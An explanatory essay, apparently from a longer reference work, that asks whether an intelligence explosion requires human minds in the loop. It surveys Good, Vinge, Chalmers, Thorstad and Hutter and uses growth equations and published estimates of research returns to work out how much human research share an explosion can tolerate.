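# Does an intelligence explosion need human minds inside the machine network?

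## What an intelligence explosion is, and what absorbing human minds could mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which intelligent systems design more intelligent successors, which design better ones in turn, soon producing systems far more intelligent than any human. It is the best-known version of the technological singularity, a point past which technology changes human life so deeply that earlier experience is no longer a guide. People disagree about whether this can happen and whether it has already begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, said the world was already in it.

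Most writers on the intelligence explosion describe machines improving machines. Others describe a system that includes people, such as a worldwide network that pools human and artificial thinking, or brains with computers attached.

### Good's argument

The standard argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

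1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

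The third step follows almost directly from the definition, because a machine that beats people at everything beats them at machine design. The fourth is harder to establish, though Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come. A better designer may also face a harder design problem, and if each improvement takes more effort than the last, progress could become very slow. The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument with this gap in mind in *The Singularity* (2010).

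People appear only at the beginning of Good's account. Good thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require understanding more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and his paper offers a theory of how groups of brain cells might work together. Ultraintelligent machines then design all the later ones. In a line from the paper, preserved in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good says that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, while people have the advantage in imagination. By his definition, an ultraintelligent machine is better at imagining things too, so people must lose that advantage before the explosion starts.

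Good predicted that somebody would more likely than not build the machine before 2000, but nobody did. His guess that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" was much closer, since today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks.

### Vinge's four routes

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways technology might produce an intelligence greater than ours. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the paper at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center.

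| Route | What becomes superhuman | Are human minds part of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computers "wake up" | A machine | No |
| Networks "wake up" | A large computer network together with its users | Yes |
| Intimate interfaces | People working through very close links to computers | Yes |
| Biological enhancement | People with improved natural intellects | Yes, but with no machine network |

Human minds are part of the result in three of the four routes. Whichever route came first, Vinge expected the new intelligence to speed up progress and create still more intelligent entities on a shorter time scale. He said he would be surprised if the breakthrough came before 2005 or after 2030.

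Vinge grouped the network and interface routes under the name "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely much easier than pure AI. Human beings already embody solutions to the hardest development problems, he reasoned, so building outwards from a working mind should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then constructing one. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He thought the worldwide Internet was progressing fastest of the projects he listed and might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

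"Easier" is a claim about effort, though, and perhaps about which route gets there first. Vinge listed a computer that is awake as the first route and gave no argument that it needs people inside it. He also wrote that if nobody manages to automate the complicated work of designing better hardware, performance will level off, leaving very powerful machines but no intelligence explosion.

### What kind of claim a singularity hypothesis is

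AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, reports that researchers in the field have largely dropped the word "singularity" because writers have used it so loosely. In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection of essays for and against the idea, Eden, Moor and colleagues found that accounts of the singularity disagree about its causes, its timing, and even whether it is an event or a period. All the accounts included acceleration and a discontinuity in human history. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a break in history.

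The meaning of "singularity" depends heavily on which quantity is chosen. Eden and colleagues mention computations per second per dollar, economic output and the density of energy flow. In the 1900s, the American writer Henry Adams measured progress by the coal that society burned, and his formulas put the singularity at about 2025. An intelligence explosion is a singularity in which the quantity is intelligence and it grows by the mechanism Good described. Chalmers treats this as perhaps the core sense of "singularity".

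"Accelerating" is ambiguous too, because it can describe exponential or hyperbolic growth. A quantity that grows exponentially rises by the same percentage each year, which can be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. Most authors mean hyperbolic growth, which is faster because the percentage rate itself keeps rising. If I is the level of intelligence, exponential growth follows dI/dt = rI, where r is a fixed rate. The simplest hyperbolic growth follows dI/dt = kI², where k is a constant, so doubling the intelligence quadruples the speed at which it grows. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the next takes six and the next three, and infinitely many doublings fit within twenty-four months.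 In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so growth of this kind must eventually stop, and the hypothesis holds only if it stops late. Thorstad gives world population as a cautionary example. Economic models suggest that it grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026 if such growth continued. The United Nations projection that Thorstad quotes instead shows population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

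Those who argue that an intelligence explosion would be a break in history have in mind a machine far more intelligent than humans. Chalmers considers one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Eden and colleagues also sort the hypotheses into two scenarios. In one, software minds improve themselves in runaway cycles. In the other, which they call a "biointelligence explosion", people use technology to enhance their own minds until a posthuman race appears. Some authors expect those posthumans to keep a biological core, and others expect working copies of human brains running as software.

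A network of people and computers fits neither scenario well. Eden and colleagues cite Vinge's essay as a source for the machine scenario, although two of his four routes combine people with machines. The idea of joining people to machines also has a long history. Their chapter notes that Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, in a 1955 book, wrote about a global system of computation and communication, a global society, and a "critical point" towards which progress was accelerating.

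### Three grades of absorption

Present-day AI gives the idea of human minds inside a machine network a more definite meaning than it had for Teilhard or Vinge. A language model is a program that calculates what is likely to come next in a stretch of text. It writes by adding a likely piece and repeating the calculation. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its output fits a large stock of examples, the training data. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, checking the result of each action before it chooses the next. Agents that do AI research could complete the loop that Good described, usually called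 recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the system, or the research process, that produces its successors.

"Absorption" here means making human thinking a working part of a machine network, and it comes in grades.

The loosest sense of absorbing human minds is using their **recorded work**. A plumber explains on a web forum how to stop a tap from dripping, and ten years later a company trains a language model on text that includes the answer. The plumber's reasoning contributes to what the model can do, although the plumber does not take part, may never learn of it, and may have died by then.

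**Participation** requires living people. On Wikipedia, for example, one volunteer corrects a date, another adds a source, and a program removes vandalism before either notices it. The result depends on people and software responding to one another. If the people leave, the articles remain but are no longer corrected. Vinge's example was Usenet, a system of discussion groups on the early Internet. He thought the computer systems of the day would have broken down under their own complexity without the help that Usenet's "group mind" gave the staff who ran them.

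The closest grade is a **neural link**, a physical connection between a nervous system and a machine. Cochlear implants, a familiar example, turn sound into electrical pulses and deliver them to the auditory nerve. They restore a sense, which is far from merging a person's thoughts with a computer. Vinge thought that direct links into the brain were feasible at low data rates, and that even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients. He thought that adding a fast connection to the brain's existing pathways would be vastly harder.

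Evidence for one grade of absorption does little to support another. Language models learned from recorded human writing, but that is no reason to think an intelligence explosion requires electrodes in anyone's brain.

### Three senses of "requires"

The statement "an intelligence explosion requires human minds" can mean at least three things.

An intelligence explosion could need human minds in three senses. They may be needed in principle, so that no explosion is possible without them, however good the machines become. They may be needed to start it, so that the process depends on human thinking at some stage but can later do without it. Or they may be needed to keep it going at speed, because machines left to themselves would stall or improve too slowly for anyone to call it an explosion.

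In Good's account, whether an intelligence explosion requires human minds depends on what "requires" means. He thought people would have to build the first ultraintelligent machine, and would have to learn something about human thought to do it, so human minds are needed to start the explosion. Machines design everything after that, so it can continue without them. His account leaves open whether human minds are needed in principle, because even if people will build the first such machine, that doesn't prove one couldn't arise another way. Vinge was also thinking of starting conditions when he wrote that "we are the initiators" and compared the event to an avalanche, which a small thing can set off.

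The claim about speed is the hardest to settle by reasoning alone. Under the hyperbolic rule above, intelligence feeds back on its own growth. But if some of the research still depends on human thinking, that stage could limit the pace of the rest, because human brainpower does not double every few months. How much that would matter depends on how easily machine work can replace human work, which people can try to measure.

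### Expecting a merger is different from needing one

Many authors expect humans and machines to merge, most famously the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the idea of the singularity. Few say that an intelligence explosion requires such a merger. Those who come closest write about the Global Brain, the idea that people, computers and the networks joining them form one distributed intelligence. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has defended this idea for decades, and the philosopher Susan Schneider has written about a related one.

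The forecast that human minds will merge with machines is easily confused with the claim that an intelligence explosion requires them to, but the two need different evidence. Somebody who forecasts a merger has to show that the technology will work, that people will want it, and that it will arrive in time. Falling prices and rising numbers of users would support the forecast, but none of this evidence bears on whether a merger is necessary. Everyone on Earth could be wearing a brain interface while machines in a data centre did all the work of designing their successors. The merger would then have happened without being necessary for the explosion. To show that it is necessary, a writer has to identify some part of the process that machines cannot do, or cannot do fast enough, and give a reason to think that adding human minds would fix it.

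## The argument that machines can do it alone

If machines can do every step of an intelligence explosion, it can continue without human minds. Chalmers reconstructed Good's argument in 2010 to examine whether superintelligence is coming at all, but he set it out as separate premises, which makes it easy to see where people are involved and where their involvement ends.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses three labels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" is as far above us as we are above mice. The argument then runs:

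1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

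Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. When critics objected that intelligence also needs a body and a culture, Chalmers replied that designers can give an AI both.

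The second premise depends on "extendible" methods. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Having babies produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because the quality of the sex doesn't affect the child's intelligence. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

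The third premise draws on Good's explosion. Chalmers calls the first AI+ "AI1" and its creator "AI0". AI1 designs AI2, AI2 designs AI3, and so on, and each system is more intelligent than its designer by at least a fixed amount. After enough steps, the chain reaches AI++. For the chain to continue, a gain in intelligence must always bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this claim the **proportionality thesis**. In a later reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he wrote that his arguments may depend largely on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed nobody had focused on it.

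### Where people drop out

This argument needs human minds only as AI0, and even then only in practice. Chalmers describes AI0 as "human or artificial" and notes that a much less intelligent system could in principle start the chain if it were able to improve itself, though humans are the clearest known example of something that could start it. From AI1 onwards, machines do all the designing.

People could stay involved for longer if they were enhanced. Chalmers counts a person with a brain implant, or with enough technology around them to extend their mind, as partly artificial, so a sufficiently enhanced person would qualify as AI+. Such a person might start an explosion by finding further enhancements that nobody else could. But Chalmers suspects that this would be "at best a first stage", because biological tissue is slow and the brain's layout may limit what it can think. He expects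 that at some point either the enhancements will replace the biological core or somebody will design a wholly new system.

Chalmers therefore allows for absorption but does not require it. Someone who thinks human minds are indispensable has to deny one of his premises. They could reject the first premise by denying that machines without people inside them will ever match people. Or they could accept that premise and claim that the proportionality thesis holds only for systems that include people.

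### Why the outcome depends on returns

Suppose AI1 is 10 per cent more intelligent than the people who designed it. What happens next depends on returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. The table shows three cases, with the designers' intelligence set at 1.

| Gain at each generation | After 2 generations | After 10 | After 50 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
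| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 1.21 | 2.59 | 117 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.21 | Levels off at about 1.21 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.56 | No limit, but very slow |

If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the gains compound and intelligence grows without limit. If each gain is instead half the one before, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches 1.214. The machines would keep improving forever, but would never be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who built the first one.

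The last row illustrates a point from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that improve AI. Gains that shrink slowly enough can still add up without limit. Here each generation's gain is 10 per cent divided by the generation's number. This growth is too slow to be much of an explosion, since doubling the starting level takes more than 600 generations.

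The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument that the gains from one system to the next could keep shrinking. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because they require each system to beat its designer by at least a fixed amount. His logic is right, but someone still has to show that real machines would keep improving by that much.

The table does not specify who does the designing. A laboratory of people, a machine, and a network of both would all follow the top row if their gains stayed at 10 per cent, and would level off if their gains halved. Human minds would affect the outcome only if they changed the percentages. If machines working alone followed the middle row while machines working with people followed the top one, an explosion would require people. That could be true, but showing it would require evidence about what people contribute.

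Bostrom's formula for the speed of an explosion has the same feature. As Thorstad presents it, the rate at which intelligence grows equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is design effort weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is how much effort the next unit of intelligence takes. The formula doesn't distinguish between human and machine effort. Suppose people supply 100 units of effort and a machine supplies 1. After the machine's contribution has doubled ten times, it supplies 1,024 units and the people still supply 100. The people were essential at the beginning but now supply a small part of the total, at least if machines can replace their kind of work.

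#### Generations and years

The table counts generations, but a generation could take an afternoon or a decade. Chalmers imagines a machine that takes two years to design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. Each step then takes half as long as the last, as in hyperbolic growth, and the whole series fits into four years.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosion* puts much more weight on the time each generation takes than most earlier models did. Intelligence can reach infinity in a finite time only if the gains add up without limit and the generations shorten towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If every generation takes at least a month, intelligence can grow faster than any exponential curve, but it will not reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gains. According to the paper, it is highly unlikely that anyone could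 make generations arbitrarily short.

If an intelligence explosion depends on short generations, that is a problem for the idea that people must be part of the loop. When each new system has to wait for a person to read something, think about it and answer, each generation takes at least that long.

#### The evidence for proportionality

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. If anything, then, a 10 per cent gain might lead to a gain of more than 10 per cent at the next step.

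Thorstad makes two objections to this example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains would stay large through a hundred later steps. Second, it treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was and did not design computers. Both objections to the example seem right to me, but they leave the thesis unproven rather than refuted.

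Chalmers passes on a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences suggested. A superteacher is someone we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" must follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and the capacity of the brain limits how far teaching can go. Defenders of Good's argument can reply that designers can replace a machine's hardware, while teachers have to work with the brains their pupils have, but this reply works best for a system that contains no brains.

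### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow quickly for long enough to cause an explosion. He argues that the claim that it would is extraordinary, so its defenders need extraordinary evidence. A commenter under *Summary*, a forum post that condenses his paper, replied that some studies of the very long run suggest economic growth has been accelerating throughout history, and that it isn't extraordinary to expect an old pattern to continue. Adding people to the system wouldn't reduce the evidence needed, since the merged system's intelligence would have to grow just as fast to count as an explosion.

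#### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, but only because companies kept spending more. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad uses this figure against Bostrom, who attributed the steady doubling to roughly constant effort and concluded that progress gets easier as machines improve.

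The main reply is that better AI also means more researchers. Suppose an improvement lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, and the next improvement of that size takes one and a half times as much work. It will arrive in three-quarters of the time. If it needs three times as much work, it will take longer than the last one, and progress will slow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes models of this kind and notes that twice as many researchers usually get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate one another's work. So harder ideas don't rule out an explosion by themselves, and the result depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

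Thorstad writes that the growing difficulty of finding good ideas is "a feature of problems, not agents", and all his historical examples come from human research. Adding people to the machine network would therefore increase the number of researchers but not the number of ideas left to find. People would help if they could see ideas that the machines kept missing, which is possible but needs its own evidence. The reply to Thorstad also relies on a workforce that doubles when the software improves. Human researchers don't double, so his objection becomes stronger the more the work depends on them.

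#### Bottlenecks

The slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If machines cut nine hours of a ten-hour job to almost nothing but cannot shorten the last hour, the job can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects self-improving AI to meet many such obstacles. Somebody has to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and he finds it implausible that all of this could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

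Some ways of improving AI need no mining or manufacturing. A system might adjust its own parameters, or rewrite the software around it, on existing computers. Each round of improvement could then be much faster than one that needs new chips. But it would still take time, and existing computers can support only so many experiments. Chalmers also expects more intelligent systems to keep inventing new methods, so that an obstacle for one generation need not stop the next. That hope is reasonable, but it assumes the continued gains that Thorstad questions.

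This objection could become an argument for absorption if the slow part is some sort of judgement or invention that machines are bad at. People could supply it, and the explosion might stall without them. If the slow part is pouring concrete for a power station, extra minds of any kind will do little to help. People could equally well be the slow part, in which case removing them would speed things up.

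Chalmers raises a related worry that he calls a correlation obstacle. Machines might keep getting better at programming without getting much better at science or at solving social problems. People could fill the gaps for a while, but their abilities would not be exploding, so the combined system would be superhuman at some things and roughly human at others.

#### Physical limits

Thorstad's next reason for doubt is that there are physical and financial limits on improving chips. Packing more transistors onto a chip takes more energy and produces more heat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Even if people find ways around these limits, growth will probably slow while they look.

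The disagreement is over how high the ceiling is. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the highest intelligence that physics permits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that a model of explosive growth can be useful even if it eventually fails. The early part of a curve that later levels off can look explosive, and if the curve levels off at a million times its starting height, that early part covers nearly everything people care about. Including human minds in the network would not remove the physical limits, because the network would still need energy and its computers would still overheat.

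#### Intelligence grows more slowly than hardware

The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a roughly 33-million-fold increase. Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power people used rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If intelligence behaves like that, then even exponential growth in intelligence would need hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

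This evidence depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the Elo ratings of chess and Go players are logarithms of their underlying strength. On the usual chess scale, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly if measured by its rating and exponentially if measured by its odds, and neither description is more correct.

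The reply weakens Thorstad's case for the two games, but it doesn't show that his opponents are right. It also doesn't cover the other three fields, where performance isn't measured by Elo rating. Chalmers admits that his own argument would fail on some scales, perhaps including a logarithmic one, so he limits it to measures that fit our ordinary sense of intelligence. Until people agree on such a measure, arguments about the shape of the curve will be hard to settle.

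A system that merged humans with machines would face the same difficulty. Connecting a million people to a network might add a lot of thinking at once, but it would not change how much intelligence the next thousandfold increase in hardware adds.

#### How much explosion is left

One point of dispute is how long the growth has to last. In the discussion under *Summary*, one participant says the paper requires sustained growth because a short burst would end as population growth did, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Another thinks a few days might be enough, because the break comes when humans stop being the most intelligent agents in the world. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position on the recent philosophical criticism. It describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but calls it credible that self-improvement could quickly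 change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

Thorstad's objections seriously weaken the claim that an intelligence explosion is certain, but they give much less support to the claim that it needs people. Except for some bottlenecks, they apply as much to a merged system of humans and machines as to a machine alone, and his point about scarce ideas may apply more to the merged system.

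### Speed, intelligence and who would notice

In case returns diminish, Chalmers also argues from speed. He describes a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. It might be no cleverer than they were, but he thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter distinguishes speed from intelligence more carefully. He observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. In his example of a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, a faster player would soon have nothing left to improve, because perfect play is easy to learn. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no practical computer can calculate it. Hutter's general measure of intelligence, which averages performance over every computable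 environment, also has a maximum. He doubts that humans are close to it but says he cannot rule it out.

Hutter explores what speed alone would do by imagining a society of software minds in a simulated world. He calls these minds insiders and the biological humans watching them outsiders. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the insiders notice nothing, because their clocks, conversations and thoughts keep the same pace relative to one another. They could detect the change only by observing the real world outside, which would appear to slow down.

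Outsiders could at first record events and replay them slowly, though they would fall further and further behind. Later their equipment would fail to keep up, leaving them with only rough statistics. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so an advanced society that stored its information efficiently might look like noise from outside. Neither insiders nor outsiders would then perceive an explosion, and Hutter asks whether one would have happened at all.

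Chalmers thinks both groups would notice more than that. Some processes would probably not speed up, which would give insiders a comparison, and better algorithms would change how they think as well as how fast. An explosion would also be likely to affect the world outside, and could harm outsiders. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. Outsiders can safely watch an inward explosion, but they have to compete with an outward one for resources, and he expects them to lose.

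Hutter also considers using the extra computing power to enlarge the population without speeding up its members. A bigger society may produce more inventions per year, and the whole might behave like one very intelligent organism, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. But he sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more individuals take part in them.

People who wanted to keep following events would have a reason to connect their brains to the machines. Hutter thinks this would work only temporarily. The insiders could slow down and pass on information, but only as fast as a human brain could take it in. An augmented brain could go further, but most of the growth would happen in the artificial part, until the biological part contributed nothing important.

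## How much human research the loop still needs

Thorstad and his critics disagree about whether a workforce of machine researchers could grow fast enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Economists model these two effects with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Adding human researchers to the equation shows how much of the work people could keep doing before they held back an intelligence explosion. Several groups have tried to estimate the equation's terms for AI, and in 2026 AI companies published figures on how much of their own research AI does.

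### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI technology and E the research effort that goes into it. The equation is:

dA/dt = δ A^φ E^λ

The left side is the speed at which the technology improves, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent φ measures how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 1, a research team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, that percentage falls as the technology improves, because the easy ideas have already been found. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They are nine economists, two of whom work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

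The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the effort doubles the output if λ is 1, but raises it by only 74 per cent if λ is 0.8.

For example, if φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, each doubling of the technology takes a fixed team of people about one and a half times as long as the one before. If machines do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, better software gets more research out of those computers. Assuming that E grows in proportion to A, the exponents add up, and the speed of improvement is proportional to A^1.2. Whenever φ + λ is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with every improvement, and growth explodes. The hyperbolic rule dI/dt = kI² is the same equation with an exponent of 2, which makes growth accelerate much more sharply than an exponent of 1.2 does.

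Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* summarizes their equation as a contest between diminishing returns, which slow growth, and self-improvement, which speeds it up.

### Adding people to the equation

Real AI research uses both people and machines. How much the people matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of research can replace the other. If machine research becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to human research, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money will raise its ratio of machine to human research by σ per cent. Let L be a fixed number of people, and let M be machine effort, which grows in proportion to A.

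When σ is above 1, machines substitute for people easily enough to make people dispensable. In the extreme case, a unit of machine research does exactly what a unit of human research does, and total effort is L + M. As M grows, the human share of that total shrinks towards zero, and dismissing all the human researchers would barely slow the process. The condition for an explosion is still that φ + λ is above 1.

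When σ is exactly 1, total effort is L^s × M^(1−s), where s is the human share, between 0 and 1. Without people, L is zero and so is total effort, which makes people strictly indispensable. But only M grows, so the exponent on A becomes φ + λ(1 − s). The table keeps φ at 0.4 and λ at 0.8, and sets the technology's first doubling time to one year.

| Human share s | Exponent on A | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
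|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months |
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 8% shorter | 5.7 months |
| 0.25 | 1 | The same | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 3.5 years |
| 1 | 0.4 | 52% longer | 42 years |

At a human share of 0.1, research would stop if all the human researchers quit, but if they stay it explodes, even if there are never more of them and they never think faster. An explosion can therefore depend on human minds without their slowing it enough to prevent it. At a share of 0.25, growth is only exponential, and above that the growth rate falls over time.

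When σ is below 1, people and machines complement each other, and the fixed number of people limits how fast research can go. In the simplest case, σ is zero and no amount of machine work can make up for missing human work. Suppose people still do 5 per cent of the work in a research project and machines do the rest 100 times faster. The project then takes 0.05 + 0.95/100 = 0.0595 of its original time, so it runs about 17 times faster. Even infinitely fast machines would make it only 20 times faster. This is Thorstad's bottleneck objection, with human thinking as the slow part.

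### Faster people or fewer human tasks

A laboratory limited by that ceiling could try to speed up its people, perhaps by connecting them more closely to the machines, or it could automate their work. The table applies both approaches to the 5 per cent example.

| Change | Speed of the whole project | Ceiling with infinitely fast machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 times | 20 times |
| People work 10 times faster | 69 times | 200 times |
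| Machines take over half of the human work | 29 times | 40 times |
| Machines take over all of it | 100 times | None |

Integrating people into the machine network would help a lot here if it made them ten times faster, which is an assumption. But it would only raise the limit that human work puts on the loop's speed. Complete automation would remove that limit in one step, while integration would remove it only if people kept getting faster indefinitely.

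There is much less reason to integrate anyone in the other two cases. Where machines substitute easily for people, a laboratory can buy more machines instead. At a fixed human share of 0.1, making everyone ten times more productive would give a one-time increase of 26 per cent in total effort, and the explosion would happen without it. A fixed share of 0.5 is an exception because growth fades there, and enhancing people could prevent that. But with the same φ and λ, their productivity would have to keep growing indefinitely at more than half the rate of machine research.

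So the economic argument for absorbing human minds holds only in the narrow case where humans still have to do some of the research, that research is hard to replace with more of something else, and speeding people up is easier than automating their work.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists often combine φ and λ into one number, r = λ/(1 − φ), which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. In the example above, r is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. If machines do all the research, an explosion requires r to be above 1, which is equivalent to the earlier condition. If people keep a fixed share s, it requires r(1 − s) to be above 1, so s must be below 1 − 1/r.

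In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, lists the published estimates of r alongside his own. Two come from Forethought, a research group that has studied software-driven explosions. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the first, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden made the second. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r from computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it from language models and from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The last column below applies the formula 1 − 1/r to these estimates.

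| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Largest human share that allows an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 | 0–75% |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 17% |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | No explosion even at 0% |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 47% |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 21% |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 7% |

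If Tadepalli's central figure is right, leaving 10 per cent of the work to people would be enough to prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models would allow an explosion even with people doing nearly half the work. Most of the ranges include values below 1, at which no division of labour produces an explosion.

The figures disagree partly because researchers cannot observe software progress directly. They usually compare the computing power that earlier and later programs need to reach the same score, and credit the difference to better ideas. Tadepalli's sources give estimates of efficiency progress that differ by a factor of ten. In one of those sources, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as models get larger. Such gains might not continue if laboratories stopped building larger models.

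### Shrinking the human share

Assuming a fixed human share of research is a simplification, because AI systems keep taking on new tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones stressed full automation as the condition for explosive growth, because tasks left to humans become bottlenecks. Tadepalli shows that an explosion can happen without full automation. In his model, some research always remains human, but the human-only share keeps falling as AI improves. If it falls fast enough, the ceiling it places on progress rises faster than research can reach it.

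His model holds the number of people and the stock of computers fixed. AI progress feeds back into research through capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research each unit of computing power yields on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does much more work on the tasks it can do, but people still struggle with the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers are spread over more tasks and the total amount of machine labour doesn't grow.

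If α is the share of tasks that AI can do, the most research the laboratory can produce, even with unlimited machine labour, is L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)). With 5 per cent of tasks left to people and σ at zero, the ceiling is again 20 times what the people could produce alone. It rises to 400 times at σ = 0.5 and about 2,200 times at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. At these higher values, extra machine work can partly make up for scarce human work, so the same 5 per cent limits research far less. The claim that people will be a bottleneck therefore depends on how replaceable their work is, as well as how much of it remains.

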